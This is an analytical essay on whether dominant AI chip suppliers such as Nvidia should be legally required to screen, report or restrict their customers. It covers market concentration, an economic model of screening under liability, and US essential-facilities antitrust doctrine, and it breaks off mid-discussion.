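# Dominant AI chip suppliers as chokepoints for AI safety obligations

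## Who supplies AI chips, and what duties could be placed on them

Companies train and run advanced AI systems on accelerators, processors that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), originally made for video games, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), designed for AI. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators working in parallel. Few companies design them, and Nvidia earns most of the money. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 110% on the year before. Across the whole company, it kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs.

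This concentration makes the suppliers, the companies that design and sell accelerators, look like convenient targets for regulation. A government that wants to know who is building large AI systems, or to stop certain people from building them, could try to watch every buyer or could instruct a handful of sellers. A gatekeeper duty legally requires a firm to prevent or report wrongdoing by others who depend on its product, and banks have had such duties for decades. For accelerators, the three main options are checking customers before a sale, reporting sales to a public authority, and selling only to buyers who meet safety conditions. Whether the suppliers' market position justifies any of these duties depends on how much of the world's AI computing power they supply and how much they can find out about the people who end up using it.

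### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the B200, an accelerator that went on sale in late 2024, but owns no factory. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background paper for the OECD's competition committee, describes chip design as the work of thousands of engineers over several years, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The engineers rely on specialised design software and ready-made circuit blocks, and three firms (Cadence, Synopsys and Arm) hold well over half of both markets. These firms know that Nvidia is a customer but have no reason to know who Nvidia's own customers are.

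Nvidia sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. For accelerators, that is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technologies. TSMC prints the circuits with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. TSMC knows the design and the quantity, but its customer is Nvidia, and its orders need not name the final buyer. TSMC is one step further removed with a TPU. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Google designs the architecture, and the chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google.

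The B200 also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix has over half of that market, followed by Samsung and Micron. In the packaging step, a factory joins the memory to the processor, which in the B200 is two separate pieces of silicon, then seals and tests the assembled chip. Companies such as ASE and Amkor specialize in packaging, but TSMC increasingly packages the most advanced chips itself. Memory makers and packagers know as little about the final buyer as the foundry does. Epoch AI estimates that the B200 costs about $6,400 to produce. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its price at $30,000 to $40,000.

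Accelerators have to be built into servers before they can be used. Most B200s end up in a rack called the NVL72, which holds 72 of them along with ordinary processors and networking gear and costs roughly $3.2 million to $3.5 million. One 2023 estimate attributed a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to servers it packaged itself, with companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembling or selling the rest. Nvidia therefore often reaches the final customer indirectly, through a server maker or a distributor. The server maker has the customer's name, a delivery address and usually a support contract, but if a distributor stands in between, only the distributor may have the name. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the top five cloud companies bring in a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so Nvidia presumably knows its biggest buyers whatever the route, but it has to ask who the customer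 is for smaller orders.

The company that buys AI chips may not be the one that uses them. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and much of the industry rents. Oracle has a $300 billion contract to supply computing power to OpenAI, and smaller compute providers (companies that rent out accelerators, usually as a cloud service) such as CoreWeave and Nebius have no other business. Customers with remote access use the accelerators over a network without owning them. Nvidia could therefore check an order from Oracle thoroughly without learning who would use the chips.

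The companies in the supply chain with the fewest competitors therefore tend to know the least about who uses the chips. ASML and TSMC have almost no competitors, but they can see very little of who trains which models. Compute providers know who has logged in, but there are many of them and new ones appear every month. Chip suppliers fall between these two groups, since they are fairly few and partly informed about users. That middle position is most of their appeal as gatekeepers and also the main reason to doubt how well they could do the job.

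### How concentrated the supply is

The most often quoted figure for Nvidia's market share is over 80%. Jackson and Hogg give this as its share of GPUs used for AI, which excludes Google's and Amazon's accelerators because they are not GPUs. Epoch AI counts accelerators of every kind, weighted by computing power, and puts Nvidia's share at a little over 60%, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest.

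Comparing chips by computing power requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the "H100-equivalent", named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chips' specifications, but their performance in practice also depends on memory, networking and software.

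Suppliers' market shares depend on the measure used. The shares below come from Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2024. That quarter is old but convenient, because Nvidia was then selling only two main product lines.

| Designer | Share of units | Share of computing power | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 47% | 61% | 80% |
| Google | 25% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 17% | 10% | 2% |
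| AMD | 6% | 12% | 5% |
| Huawei | 5% | 3% | 6% |

Counting units treats a weak chip the same as a powerful one. That quarter, Nvidia shipped about 274,000 H20s, a model it had cut down for the Chinese market, and together they had the computing power of about 41,000 H100s. The definition of "one chip" also varies. Huang announced in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped six million GPUs of the B200's generation, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so buyers had received three million accelerators.

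Spending, by contrast, overstates Nvidia's share of computing power, because the price of an Nvidia accelerator includes Nvidia's profit, while Epoch AI values a TPU at what Google pays Broadcom for it. On those estimates, Google's sixth-generation TPU cost about $4,400 per H100-equivalent in that quarter, against $25,000 for an H100. A good part of Nvidia's 80% share of spending therefore reflects high prices. That share is useful to a competition lawyer studying pricing power, but 61% is the better figure for designing a gatekeeper duty, because it shows how much computing power the duty would reach.

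For most of Epoch AI's estimates, the top of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom. The Amazon figures are the least reliable, and the spending column understates Amazon's spending because the data contain no price for its older chips. Epoch AI also leaves out the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though both make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

Nvidia's share also depends on whether one counts chips that are never sold. In 2024 Google and Amazon put their accelerators into their own data centres, where outsiders could rent them but not buy them. Excluding those chips as captive production raises Nvidia's share of computing power in the same quarter from 61% to 80%. An American court faced a similar question in the 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, whose share was 33%, 64% or over 90%, depending on whether one counted the metal Alcoa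 made into products itself and whether one counted recycled scrap. Judge Learned Hand included the metal Alcoa kept, reasoning that every product Alcoa made from its own ingot reduced the demand for ingot in general. The same reasoning favours counting Google's TPUs, since each one it installs is an accelerator it does not have to buy from Nvidia.

Google has since weakened the case for leaving out the big technology firms' own chips. Jackson and Hogg wrote in November 2025 that these chips were typically available only through the firms' own clouds. Eleven months later, Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, told investors that the company was placing TPU systems in customers' own data centres and supplying them through other providers, and that it had more than 100 significant TPU customers, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary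 Demand’*. Oracle will offer TPUs from 2027. *AI*, a newsletter article by Parekh (2026), reports that OpenAI, one of Nvidia's most valuable customers, plans to buy them. It also estimates that roughly $400 billion of Anthropic's almost $800 billion in computing commitments is linked to TPUs. Google is now a full supplier, though still a much smaller one than Nvidia. An analyst's forecast that Parekh reproduces puts TPU sales at $138 billion for the whole of 2028, not much more than the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre business in a single quarter of 2026.

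Market shares also depend on which region is measured. In China, Nvidia had an estimated 54% of the accelerator market in 2025 and Huawei 28%. Jackson and Hogg think trade restrictions may split the Chinese market off from the rest altogether.

Economists often boil a set of shares down to one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. With the unrounded computing-power shares from the table, the sum is

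61.2² + 13.4² + 12.4² + 9.7² + 3.3² ≈ 3,745 + 180 + 154 + 94 + 11 ≈ 4,180.

The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission classify a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The accelerator market scores about 3,190 by units and about 6,480 by spending. It is also well above the threshold by computing power, and Nvidia alone accounts for nine tenths of that score.

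### A large share, dominance and a chokepoint

The claims that Nvidia has most of the market, that it is dominant, and that it is a chokepoint each need separate evidence. People who argue for duties on suppliers tend to move quickly from one claim to the next.

Dominance is a legal judgement about a firm's power, not just a measure of its market share. In 1978 the European Court of Justice defined it as economic strength that lets a firm behave to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors and customers. In 1991 the court added that a share of 50% or more is normally enough to show it. The equivalent in American law is monopoly power, the power to control prices or exclude competition, and the threshold is higher. In the Alcoa case, Judge Hand considered a 90% share sufficient, 60 or 64% doubtful and 33% too little. Nvidia's 61% share of computing power falls in his doubtful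 range, but its share is 80%, above that range, if captive chips are excluded or the market is measured in dollars.

Courts also look beyond market share, and the other evidence on Nvidia points towards dominance. Its gross margin of 75% is hard to sustain against close rivals. Its software environment, CUDA, has become the industry standard, so a customer who leaves for AMD or Google may have to rewrite and retest years of code. However, Nvidia's largest customers are spreading their orders across suppliers, and dominance is harder to establish when buyers can switch. Competition enforcement in OECD countries has been limited so far, though some investigations are under way. Competition law allows a company to hold a dominant position but restricts its abuse. "Dominant supplier" is best read as an economic description of a supplier with enough market power to act largely independently of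 rivals and customers, which fits Nvidia well enough for most purposes.

A chokepoint is a stage of supply that nearly all users must pass through and few firms control, so a rule on those firms reaches nearly everyone. Whether a stage is a chokepoint depends on how supply is divided among all its firms, not on any single firm's share. If Nvidia had 61% of the market and 39 small rivals had 1% each, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration would be 3,760, close to the real figure. But a duty on the five largest firms would then reach only 65% of supply, whereas in the real market it would reach practically all of it.

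Nvidia can be dominant without being a chokepoint, whereas TSMC is both. A developer Nvidia turned away in late 2026 could order from AMD, buy or rent TPUs, rent Amazon's chips, or rent Nvidia accelerators from a compute provider. In the quarter shown in the table, a duty on Nvidia alone would have missed about two fifths of the new computing power. A duty on Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together would have covered about 97% of what Epoch AI tracks, if it applied to chips the makers keep as well as chips they sell.

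Some customers can also switch away from Nvidia more easily than others. A university group whose code runs only on CUDA is more or less stuck, but a company with billions to spend can hire people to move its models to another chip. OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to do this for TPUs. Nvidia's hold is therefore weakest over the richest developers, who also build the most powerful systems, the ones that most concern a safety regulator. Market power measured over the average customer thus overstates what a duty on one supplier could achieve.

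A duty on sales would not cover accelerators already installed, but their share of total capacity would shrink quickly if recent growth continued. According to Epoch AI, total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, chips installed before the duty began would make up about 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. If growth slowed, their share would fall more slowly.

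### Three duties and one order

Suppose a newly founded compute provider in Malaysia asks a server maker for 100 NVL72 racks. These contain 7,200 accelerators and cost about $320 million to $350 million.

Customer screening, known in banking as know-your-customer (KYC), means checking before a sale who the buyer and final user are and what they will do with the product. The supplier, or the server maker on its behalf, would find out who owns the Malaysian company, where its money comes from and whom it expects as tenants. It could also check that the site exists and has a large enough power connection, since 100 such racks draw about 12 megawatts, too much for an ordinary office building. The supplier would refuse the order if the answers were inconsistent. Otherwise, it would ship the racks, and its work would be largely over.

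Under a reporting duty, the supplier tells a public authority about sales, transfers, locations or suspicious orders. For this order, it would file the buyer's name, the address and the serial numbers. The sale can go ahead, and the authority is responsible for interpreting the information. If 30 of the racks leave the building six months later for a country to which the supplier was not allowed to sell, that is diversion, and an official can use the serial numbers to start investigating. Reports on refused orders are also useful, because a buyer whom one supplier turns away will probably try the next, and neither supplier can see that this has happened.

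The most far-reaching duty is conditional access, under which the supplier may provide accelerators only to buyers who meet stated conditions and continue to meet them. The Malaysian company might have to secure its tenants' models against theft, identify every tenant who rents more than a certain amount of computing power, and let outside experts test any very large model before its release. Someone must judge whether the company complies, and Nvidia has no particular skill at this. Someone must also act if the company stops complying after the chips are installed, when the supplier can only withhold future orders, spare parts and software support. A public body could assess buyers and issue certificates, so that the supplier would only have to check that a buyer has one.

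The purpose of a duty matters as much as its form. The rules now in force for accelerators are mostly export controls, meant to keep computing power from a rival state, chiefly China. Officials applying them need to know how powerful the chip is, where it is going and who ultimately controls the buyer. Nvidia made the H20 to keep selling in China under these rules. Epoch AI puts the chip's computing power at about 15% of an H100's, and the US government stopped its sale in China in April 2025.

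A rule meant to make AI development safer would depend on how the buyer behaves: whether it tests its models, guards them against theft and limits what they can do. An export official and a safety official can therefore disagree about the same order. If the Malaysian company is a front for a Chinese laboratory with exemplary testing, the export official should stop the sale, while the safety official might have no complaint. The reverse is true of an American developer with careless testing, which is a far more common kind of customer. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while the five big American cloud and internet companies owned 71%. Most of the computing power that a safety rule would need to cover thus belongs to firms that export controls were never meant to restrict, and stopping every diverted shipment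 to China would not change how a supplier's American customers test their models.

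## The argument for making suppliers police their customers

The argument for gatekeeper duties on accelerator suppliers has five premises:

1. A few suppliers provide nearly all accelerators, so a rule on them reaches nearly all users.
2. Suppliers can detect which buyers will misuse the chips.
3. Suppliers can stop the misuse at a tolerable cost.
4. Enforcement against the users themselves is not enough.
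5. A buyer whom one supplier turns away cannot easily go elsewhere.

The conclusion is that the law should require suppliers to police their customers. The premises are fairly strong when the misuse is diversion, but much weaker when it is the careless development of dangerous models.

### Gatekeepers and enforcer-firms

The legal theory predates the AI chip industry. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but did not commit or chiefly profit from. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for cases where a private party can disrupt misconduct by withholding its cooperation, as an auditor does by refusing to sign false accounts.

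*Individuals as Gatekeepers* (Hu, 2021), an article on the misuse of personal data, restates Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeper liability. Direct deterrence of the wrongdoer must be ineffective, and the gatekeeper must lack sufficient reasons of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost and prevent it reliably. None of the conditions concerns market share. Accountants can act as gatekeepers even though many of them compete for clients, because American law requires every listed company to have an accountant certify its annual report.

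The link between concentration and gatekeeping comes from later work on the internet. Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley argued in 2005 that responsibility should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. They thought this party was increasingly an intermediary online, because wrongdoers were anonymous and intermediaries could monitor users at little expense. They considered payment firms especially effective enforcers because so few companies handle card payments that an illegal casino would struggle to replace the ones that cut it off. They thought making intermediaries responsible would achieve less where users could switch to peer-to-peer networks that no company runs, or where intermediaries already had commercial reasons to act, as with spam and viruses.

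American agencies have since given such work to some of the largest companies. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how Facebook must monitor the privacy safeguards of app developers, BP must audit the operators of offshore oil platforms, and American Express must watch debt collectors and call centres for deceptive practices. Each company writes a right of inspection into its contracts and must pressure or punish any violator it finds.

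Van Loo calls these companies enforcer-firms and thinks they have more power than auditors. An auditor who refuses to sign may lose the client to a more lenient one. An enforcer-firm is usually the client itself, or a partner the other business badly needs, so it can do great damage by ending the relationship. Nvidia would have that power over the newly founded Malaysian compute provider in the earlier example. It has much less over its largest customers, the big cloud companies, some of which design their own chips. If Nvidia were strict with them, it would risk losing their business, as a strict auditor does with its clients.

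Van Loo gives the model qualified support. Agencies often create these duties through guidance and court orders, with little public involvement, and he warns that poor design would produce "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". If Nvidia turned down the Malaysian company, it might have good evidence, be overcautious or want to favour another customer, and the company might never find out which. He also sees an advantage in using large firms, because an agency that already regulates them can supervise them more easily than it could supervise a new class of inspectors.

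### How far the premises hold

The claim about reach is the most secure, as long as the duty covers Google, AMD and Amazon as well as Nvidia.

Hardware is also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point to its concentrated supply chain and to three other properties:

- **Detectability:** training a large model often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
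- **Excludability:** a seller can physically withhold a chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.
- **Quantifiability:** people can measure, report and verify computing power, so a rule can apply above a set amount.

These properties make it possible to govern computing power, but they do not show that the chip supplier should do it. A large data centre is detectable, but nobody can tell from its size or electricity bill whether its operators test their models. Buyers are easiest to exclude before delivery, because afterwards they own a machine that may run for years. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls could expose commercial secrets, concentrate power and encourage evasion. They recommend exempting small-scale computing and using such controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.

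The weakest premise is that suppliers can detect misuse. In an analysis of personal data, Hu argues that people who hand over data should be suspicious when the recipient wants more than its service needs, or when it is a "high-risk intermediary", a business likely to pass the data on to wrongdoers. The equivalent signs that a seller of accelerators could reasonably notice would be an order far too large for the buyer's business and a reseller that never checks its own customers. Both are signs of diversion, but there is no comparable sign of careless development at the time of sale, when the buyer may not have decided what to train.

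Online platforms are better placed than chip suppliers to police their customers because the activity takes place on the platforms' own systems, where they can monitor it continuously. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that platforms can now use automated monitoring to catch bad actors, which weakens the economic case for shielding them from liability. Chip suppliers can't monitor their customers this way after delivery.

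Whether direct enforcement is enough also depends on the kind of misuse. Hu explains that it tends to fail when the wrongdoer is hard to identify, lives abroad or has few assets, and that it works better against established organisations, which have reputations to lose, money to pay damages and employees who may blow the whistle. Direct enforcement is therefore likely to fail against a shell company that buys accelerators for a forbidden customer, but a government that wants a large American AI developer to test its models can order it to do so.

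The threat of damages may not deter even a rich developer enough, because it could not pay for a catastrophe. Spier and Van Loo make a similar point about platforms, where many bad actors are judgment-proof (too poor to pay what they owe). But Nvidia could not pay for a large enough catastrophe either. Rules that apply before the harm occurs would address this problem better, and a government can impose those on developers directly.

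The argument depends on rejected buyers struggling to find another source. That premise is clearly weaker for accelerators than for card payments, because an illegal casino needs its card network for every new payment, while a buyer of accelerators has to succeed only once. How often rejected buyers do find another source is an empirical question.

The five premises omit Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to act. That condition probably holds here. Spier and Van Loo note that a platform has little financial incentive to protect people outside its network, and the likely victims of a diverted accelerator are not Nvidia's customers.

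### A model of screening

Grimmelmann, a law professor, and the economist Pengfei Zhang offer a way to work out the cost in *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability*. They model a website that hosts users' posts. Posts have externalities, which are effects on people other than the website. Society gains more from a good post than the site earns, and a harmful post hurts outsiders. The site knows only the probability that a post is harmful. It can leave the post up, take it down, or pay to find out whether it is harmful before deciding.

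The same model can describe a chip sale. Suppose that a sale is worth 50 to society, including the seller's profit. There is a 2% chance that the buyer is a diverter, in which case the sale causes harm of 1,000. A check costs 12 and always identifies a diverter. Society's three options are then worth:

- Sell without checking: 50 − (0.02 × 1,000) = 30
- Check, and sell only to honest buyers: (0.98 × 50) − 12 = 37
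- Refuse the order: 0

Checking the buyer is best for society, but what the seller does depends on how much it earns from the sale and whether it is liable. Under strict liability, a seller pays for all the harm its buyers cause, however careful it was. The table compares a low-margin seller, which earns 10, with a high-margin seller, which earns 40.

| Choice | Value to society | Low-margin seller, no liability | Low-margin seller, strict liability | High-margin seller, no liability | High-margin seller, strict liability |
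|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell without checking | 30 | **10** | −10 | **40** | 20 |
| Check first | **37** | −2.2 | −2.2 | 27.2 | **27.2** |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |

Without liability, neither seller checks the buyer, and society gets 30 from each sale instead of the 37 it would get with a check. Strict liability makes the high-margin seller check, so society gains 7. But the low-margin seller refuses the order, because it would lose money by checking and even more by selling without checking. Society then loses the full 30, even though the buyer was 98% likely to be honest.

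Let *q* be the chance of diversion, *h* the harm, *s* the value of the sale to society and *c* the cost of a check. Checking is better for society than selling without a check when *q*(*h* − *s*) > *c*, and better than refusing the sale when (1 − *q*)*s* > *c*. With the numbers above, checking is best for society when the chance of diversion is between about 1.3% and 76%. The seller should fill safer orders and reject riskier ones without checking either.

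Under strict liability, a seller applies the same two tests but replaces *s* with its own profit. The high-margin seller checks orders with a risk between about 1.3% and 70%, which is almost exactly the range that is best for society. The low-margin seller never checks, because a check costs more than its profit on the order, so it refuses every order with a risk above 1%.

Grimmelmann and Zhang show that, under their assumptions, strict liability always leads websites to remove too much content, because the site pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. This problem shrinks as a seller's profit approaches the full value of the sale.

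### What the model implies for dominant suppliers

The model gives an economic reason to place duties on dominant suppliers, separate from how many users they reach. Market power tends to raise profit margins, and a seller with a high margin would rather pay for a check than lose the sale. Even at the low end of Nvidia's price range, the accelerators in the Malaysian order sell for an estimated $170 million more than they cost to produce. Some of that difference has to cover research and other costs, but a $1 million investigation would still be well worth paying for.

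The calculation is different for the companies between Nvidia and the final customer. A distributor that keeps 3% of the price of a $300,000 server earns $9,000, so a $10,000 investigation would turn the sale into a loss. If the law made every seller equally liable, distributors might refuse unfamiliar buyers. Replacing liability with a legal duty to check would not help, because the low-margin seller in the table would lose 2.2 by checking and would still refuse the sale. A public authority could solve the problem by paying a little over 2.2 towards each check, or by running the check itself.

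High margins alone do not make a supplier check its customers. Without liability, the high-margin seller earns 12.8 more by selling without checking. It would check voluntarily only if it expected each diverted sale to cost it more than 640 in lost reputation, lost export permissions or other private losses.

A shortage of chips also changes the result. When Nvidia has more orders than accelerators, it can refuse a buyer it has doubts about and sell the same chips to someone else. Refusing then costs it almost nothing, so it may not think even a cheap check is worthwhile. Society also loses less, because the chips still get used. But Nvidia would mainly refuse new companies and foreign universities, which are harder to vet than Microsoft.

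### Where the simplifications matter

The most generous assumption is that a check always works. In the example, preventing every diversion is worth 19 per order to society, against a cost of 12, so checks must prevent at least 63% of diversions to be worth their cost. If a check catches 80% of diverters and 80% of those fail to find another seller, it prevents 64% of diversions and barely breaks even.

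If half of the rejected diverters succeed elsewhere, the same check prevents only 40% of diversions and costs society more than it saves. Strict liability would not correct this, because the high-margin seller escapes liability once the diverter buys from someone else, and so would keep paying for checks. Whether rejected buyers can buy elsewhere therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the check. A supplier's dominance helps only to the extent that these buyers lack alternatives.

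The model also assumes that everyone knows the size of the harm. *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort* (2021), an analysis of social media regulation, shows that strict liability produces the right level of care when the penalty equals the cost to society. It also explains that this is hard to achieve for disinformation, because the harm takes many forms and is difficult to estimate in advance. The same is true of accelerators, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm that one diverted chip causes. If the harm in the example were 500 instead of 1,000, selling without checking would be worth 40 to society and checking only 37. If the harm were 1,000 but courts set damages at 600, the high-margin seller would stop checking.

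Liability can also discourage sellers from investigating their customers. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for its users' posts because it had chosen to moderate them, while another court had cleared CompuServe, which did not moderate. Under those rulings, a service could protect itself by ignoring what its users posted. A chip supplier would have a similar incentive if its liability depended only on what it had learned by questioning customers.

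The numbers mean little for careless development. The model assumes that a check can reveal an existing fact about the buyer. Whether a developer will test an AI model two years from now is not yet settled, so spending more on the check would not reveal it.

Liability can affect innovation as well as lead suppliers to refuse sales. Spier and Van Loo think judges and legislators have long given too much weight to the fear that liability discourages innovation. They cite research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo on medical devices, which found that, on average, high liability increased demand for new technology more than it discouraged innovation. Liability for diversion might similarly create a market for accelerators that are easier to track. The model omits this effect because it holds the cost of a check fixed.

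### Does the power to prevent harm create responsibility?

Even if all five premises were true, a critic could object that being able to prevent a harm does not make a company responsible for it. Hu sets out several versions of this objection for personal data: the person who misuses the data causes the harm, each supplier's contribution may be negligible, and the harm might have happened anyway. Nvidia could make the same points, since it sells general-purpose hardware and the buyer breaks the law.

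The objection is right about blame, but gatekeeper duties do not depend on blame. Kraakman was asking about people other than the main wrongdoers. A bank has to check its customers even if it has never laundered money, because the checks give society protection that would be hard to get otherwise and the burden is bearable. A duty justified this way should end if it stops being useful, and it cannot support ruinous penalties for things the company had no way of knowing.

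A chip supplier is involved in what its buyers do, since it takes their money and provides an essential tool. But TSMC, the memory makers and the electricity company also profit from providing something essential, so involvement cannot explain why the duty should fall on a dominant supplier in particular. Market share cannot explain it either, because a diverted Nvidia accelerator is no more dangerous than an equally powerful one from AMD. Dominance affects how much a duty would achieve and whether the company can afford to comply, but it does not make the company more culpable.

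Thompson (2016), in *Beyond Gatekeeping*, argues that debates about the responsibility of internet intermediaries should not focus on the outcomes of their decisions. Applied to chips, this would mean judging whether the supplier asked sensible questions and took warning signs seriously. A supplier that did so and was still deceived would owe nothing. This rule would also be easier to run than strict liability. In the example, any penalty above 12.8 for skipping a check would lead the high-margin seller to carry it out, so courts would not have to put a price on each diversion. Officials would still have to decide whether the checks were worth making.

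The experience of payment firms supports part of the argument and casts doubt on the rest. *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters* (MacCarthy, 2010) draws on how card companies dealt with online gambling, child pornography, drugs, tobacco and pirated music. MacCarthy is a former Visa executive, so he knows the industry from the inside and may sympathize with it. He concludes that payment firms can control specific illegal activities and have a general responsibility to keep their systems free of them. But he rejects the view that Mann and Belzley's least-cost-avoider principle is enough to justify legal duties. He argues that lawmakers should also ask whether there is a market failure, whether the benefits exceed the costs, and who ought to pay.

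MacCarthy illustrates the point about market failure with the jeweller Tiffany, which wanted eBay to screen sellers for counterfeits. eBay removed listings that Tiffany reported, but Tiffany complained that fakes often sold before it could report them. It sued eBay and lost in 2008. MacCarthy notes that Tiffany could have offered to pay eBay for the extra screening. The two companies negotiated for years without reaching a deal, which suggests to him that the screening would have cost more than it was worth to Tiffany, and that eBay was not the cheapest enforcer. He concedes that such talks can also fail for other reasons, such as the injured party hoping that a change in the law will give it the same service for free.

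The test is harder to apply to accelerators. Tiffany was a single company that could estimate its losses, whereas the potential victims of a diverted chip or a dangerous model are millions of people who cannot jointly hire Nvidia to protect them. A government could bargain on their behalf. If it wants suppliers to carry out checks but would never pay for them from its own budget, it may not believe the checks are worth the cost.

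MacCarthy's last doubt arises because card networks operate in many countries, and a payment that is legal in one may be illegal in another. He concludes that governments need to coordinate their laws if they want global companies to enforce them. Chip suppliers have the same problem, because one government can order Nvidia to refuse a customer that another wants it to serve, and better screening would not resolve the conflict.

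## Essential-facilities law: when a monopolist must share, and when it may refuse

Companies can usually choose their customers. In a 1919 case against the soap maker Colgate, the US Supreme Court affirmed that right for companies that are not trying to create or keep a monopoly. The essential-facilities doctrine is an exception, under which competition law may force a monopolist to share an input that its rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate. Albeck's *Defining "Essential Facilities" after Trinko* points out that scholars dispute almost everything about the doctrine, including where it came from and whether it is a good idea.

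Many buyers depend on Nvidia for accelerators. If accelerators were an essential facility, Nvidia might have to sell them to companies it would rather refuse. People who want Nvidia to police its customers also base their argument on this dependence, but they want Nvidia to turn some buyers away.

### How the American doctrine grew and shrank

The doctrine began with railways. By the early 1900s a group of fourteen railroads controlled both railway bridges over the Mississippi at St Louis, the main ferry and nearly all the terminals. No other railroad could run trains through the city without using their property. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court held that the arrangement violated the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It accepted that a single shared terminal was efficient and that the river and hills left little room for a second one.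 It therefore let the owners avoid a break-up if they admitted any other railroad as a co-owner on just and reasonable terms, and let non-owners use the facilities on nearly equal terms.

Otter Tail Power sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When its contracts ran out, a few towns wanted to take over local distribution. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to let its transmission lines carry power they bought elsewhere. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Otter Tail had unlawfully used its control of the lines to stop the towns from replacing it. The refusal was illegal because the towns were trying to compete with Otter Tail as well as buy a service from it.

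The next important case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), was about a company that stopped cooperating with a rival. Aspen Skiing Company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement after the smaller company rejected a low fixed share of the revenue, and then refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. The rival's share of the local market fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger company, without relying on the essential-facilities doctrine, because the company had given up sales and goodwill for no apparent business reason except to hurt a competitor.

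Lower courts had meanwhile developed the doctrine under that name. Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*, an explainer from a technology trade association, traces the name to a 1977 case about a football stadium in Washington. The clearest statement of the doctrine is in the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983). MCI sold long-distance calls, which had to pass through AT&T's local network to reach homes and offices, and AT&T had refused some of the connections. A jury's award came to $1.8 billion after the automatic tripling of antitrust damages. The appeals court agreed that the refusals were illegal but ordered a new trial on the amount. Stanford University's *The AT&T Breakup* lists the four elements that it required:

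1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor use of it.
4. Providing access is feasible, or the monopolist has no legitimate business reason to deny it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004) has made such claims much harder to win. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon, the main local telephone company in New York, to share its network with competitors. A law firm that bought its telephone service from one of those competitors sued Verizon under the Sherman Act for handling its rivals' orders badly. The court rejected the claim. It described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and distinguished it because Verizon had never chosen to deal with these rivals. The justices also worried that forced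 sharing would discourage companies from building networks and would require judges to set prices, which they have little training to do. The court saw no need to recognise or repudiate the essential-facilities doctrine itself.

Shulman argues in *Refusals to Deal* that *Trinko* and a related 2009 ruling have put the old limits on monopolists in serious doubt. The law-review article *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticises the court for deferring to monopolists on the theory that the hope of monopoly profits drives innovation. Both criticise the ruling, but their reading of its effect is hard to dispute. A buyer that sued Nvidia today for refusing to sell would start at a disadvantage.

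### Applying the MCI test to accelerators

If Nvidia rejected the Malaysian compute provider that wants 100 racks and the provider sued in an American court, the provider would first have to show that Nvidia is a monopolist. That is arguable, because Nvidia's market share depends on whether the chips that Google and Amazon keep for themselves are counted. It would be easier to show that TSMC is a monopolist.

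The second element is harder. Google, Amazon and AMD have designed competing accelerators, so duplication is possible for a large company. The Malaysian company could not design its own, but it could buy from AMD. It might reply that its tenants' software runs only on Nvidia chips. A court would have to decide whether months of rewriting code make the alternatives unreasonable or merely inconvenient.

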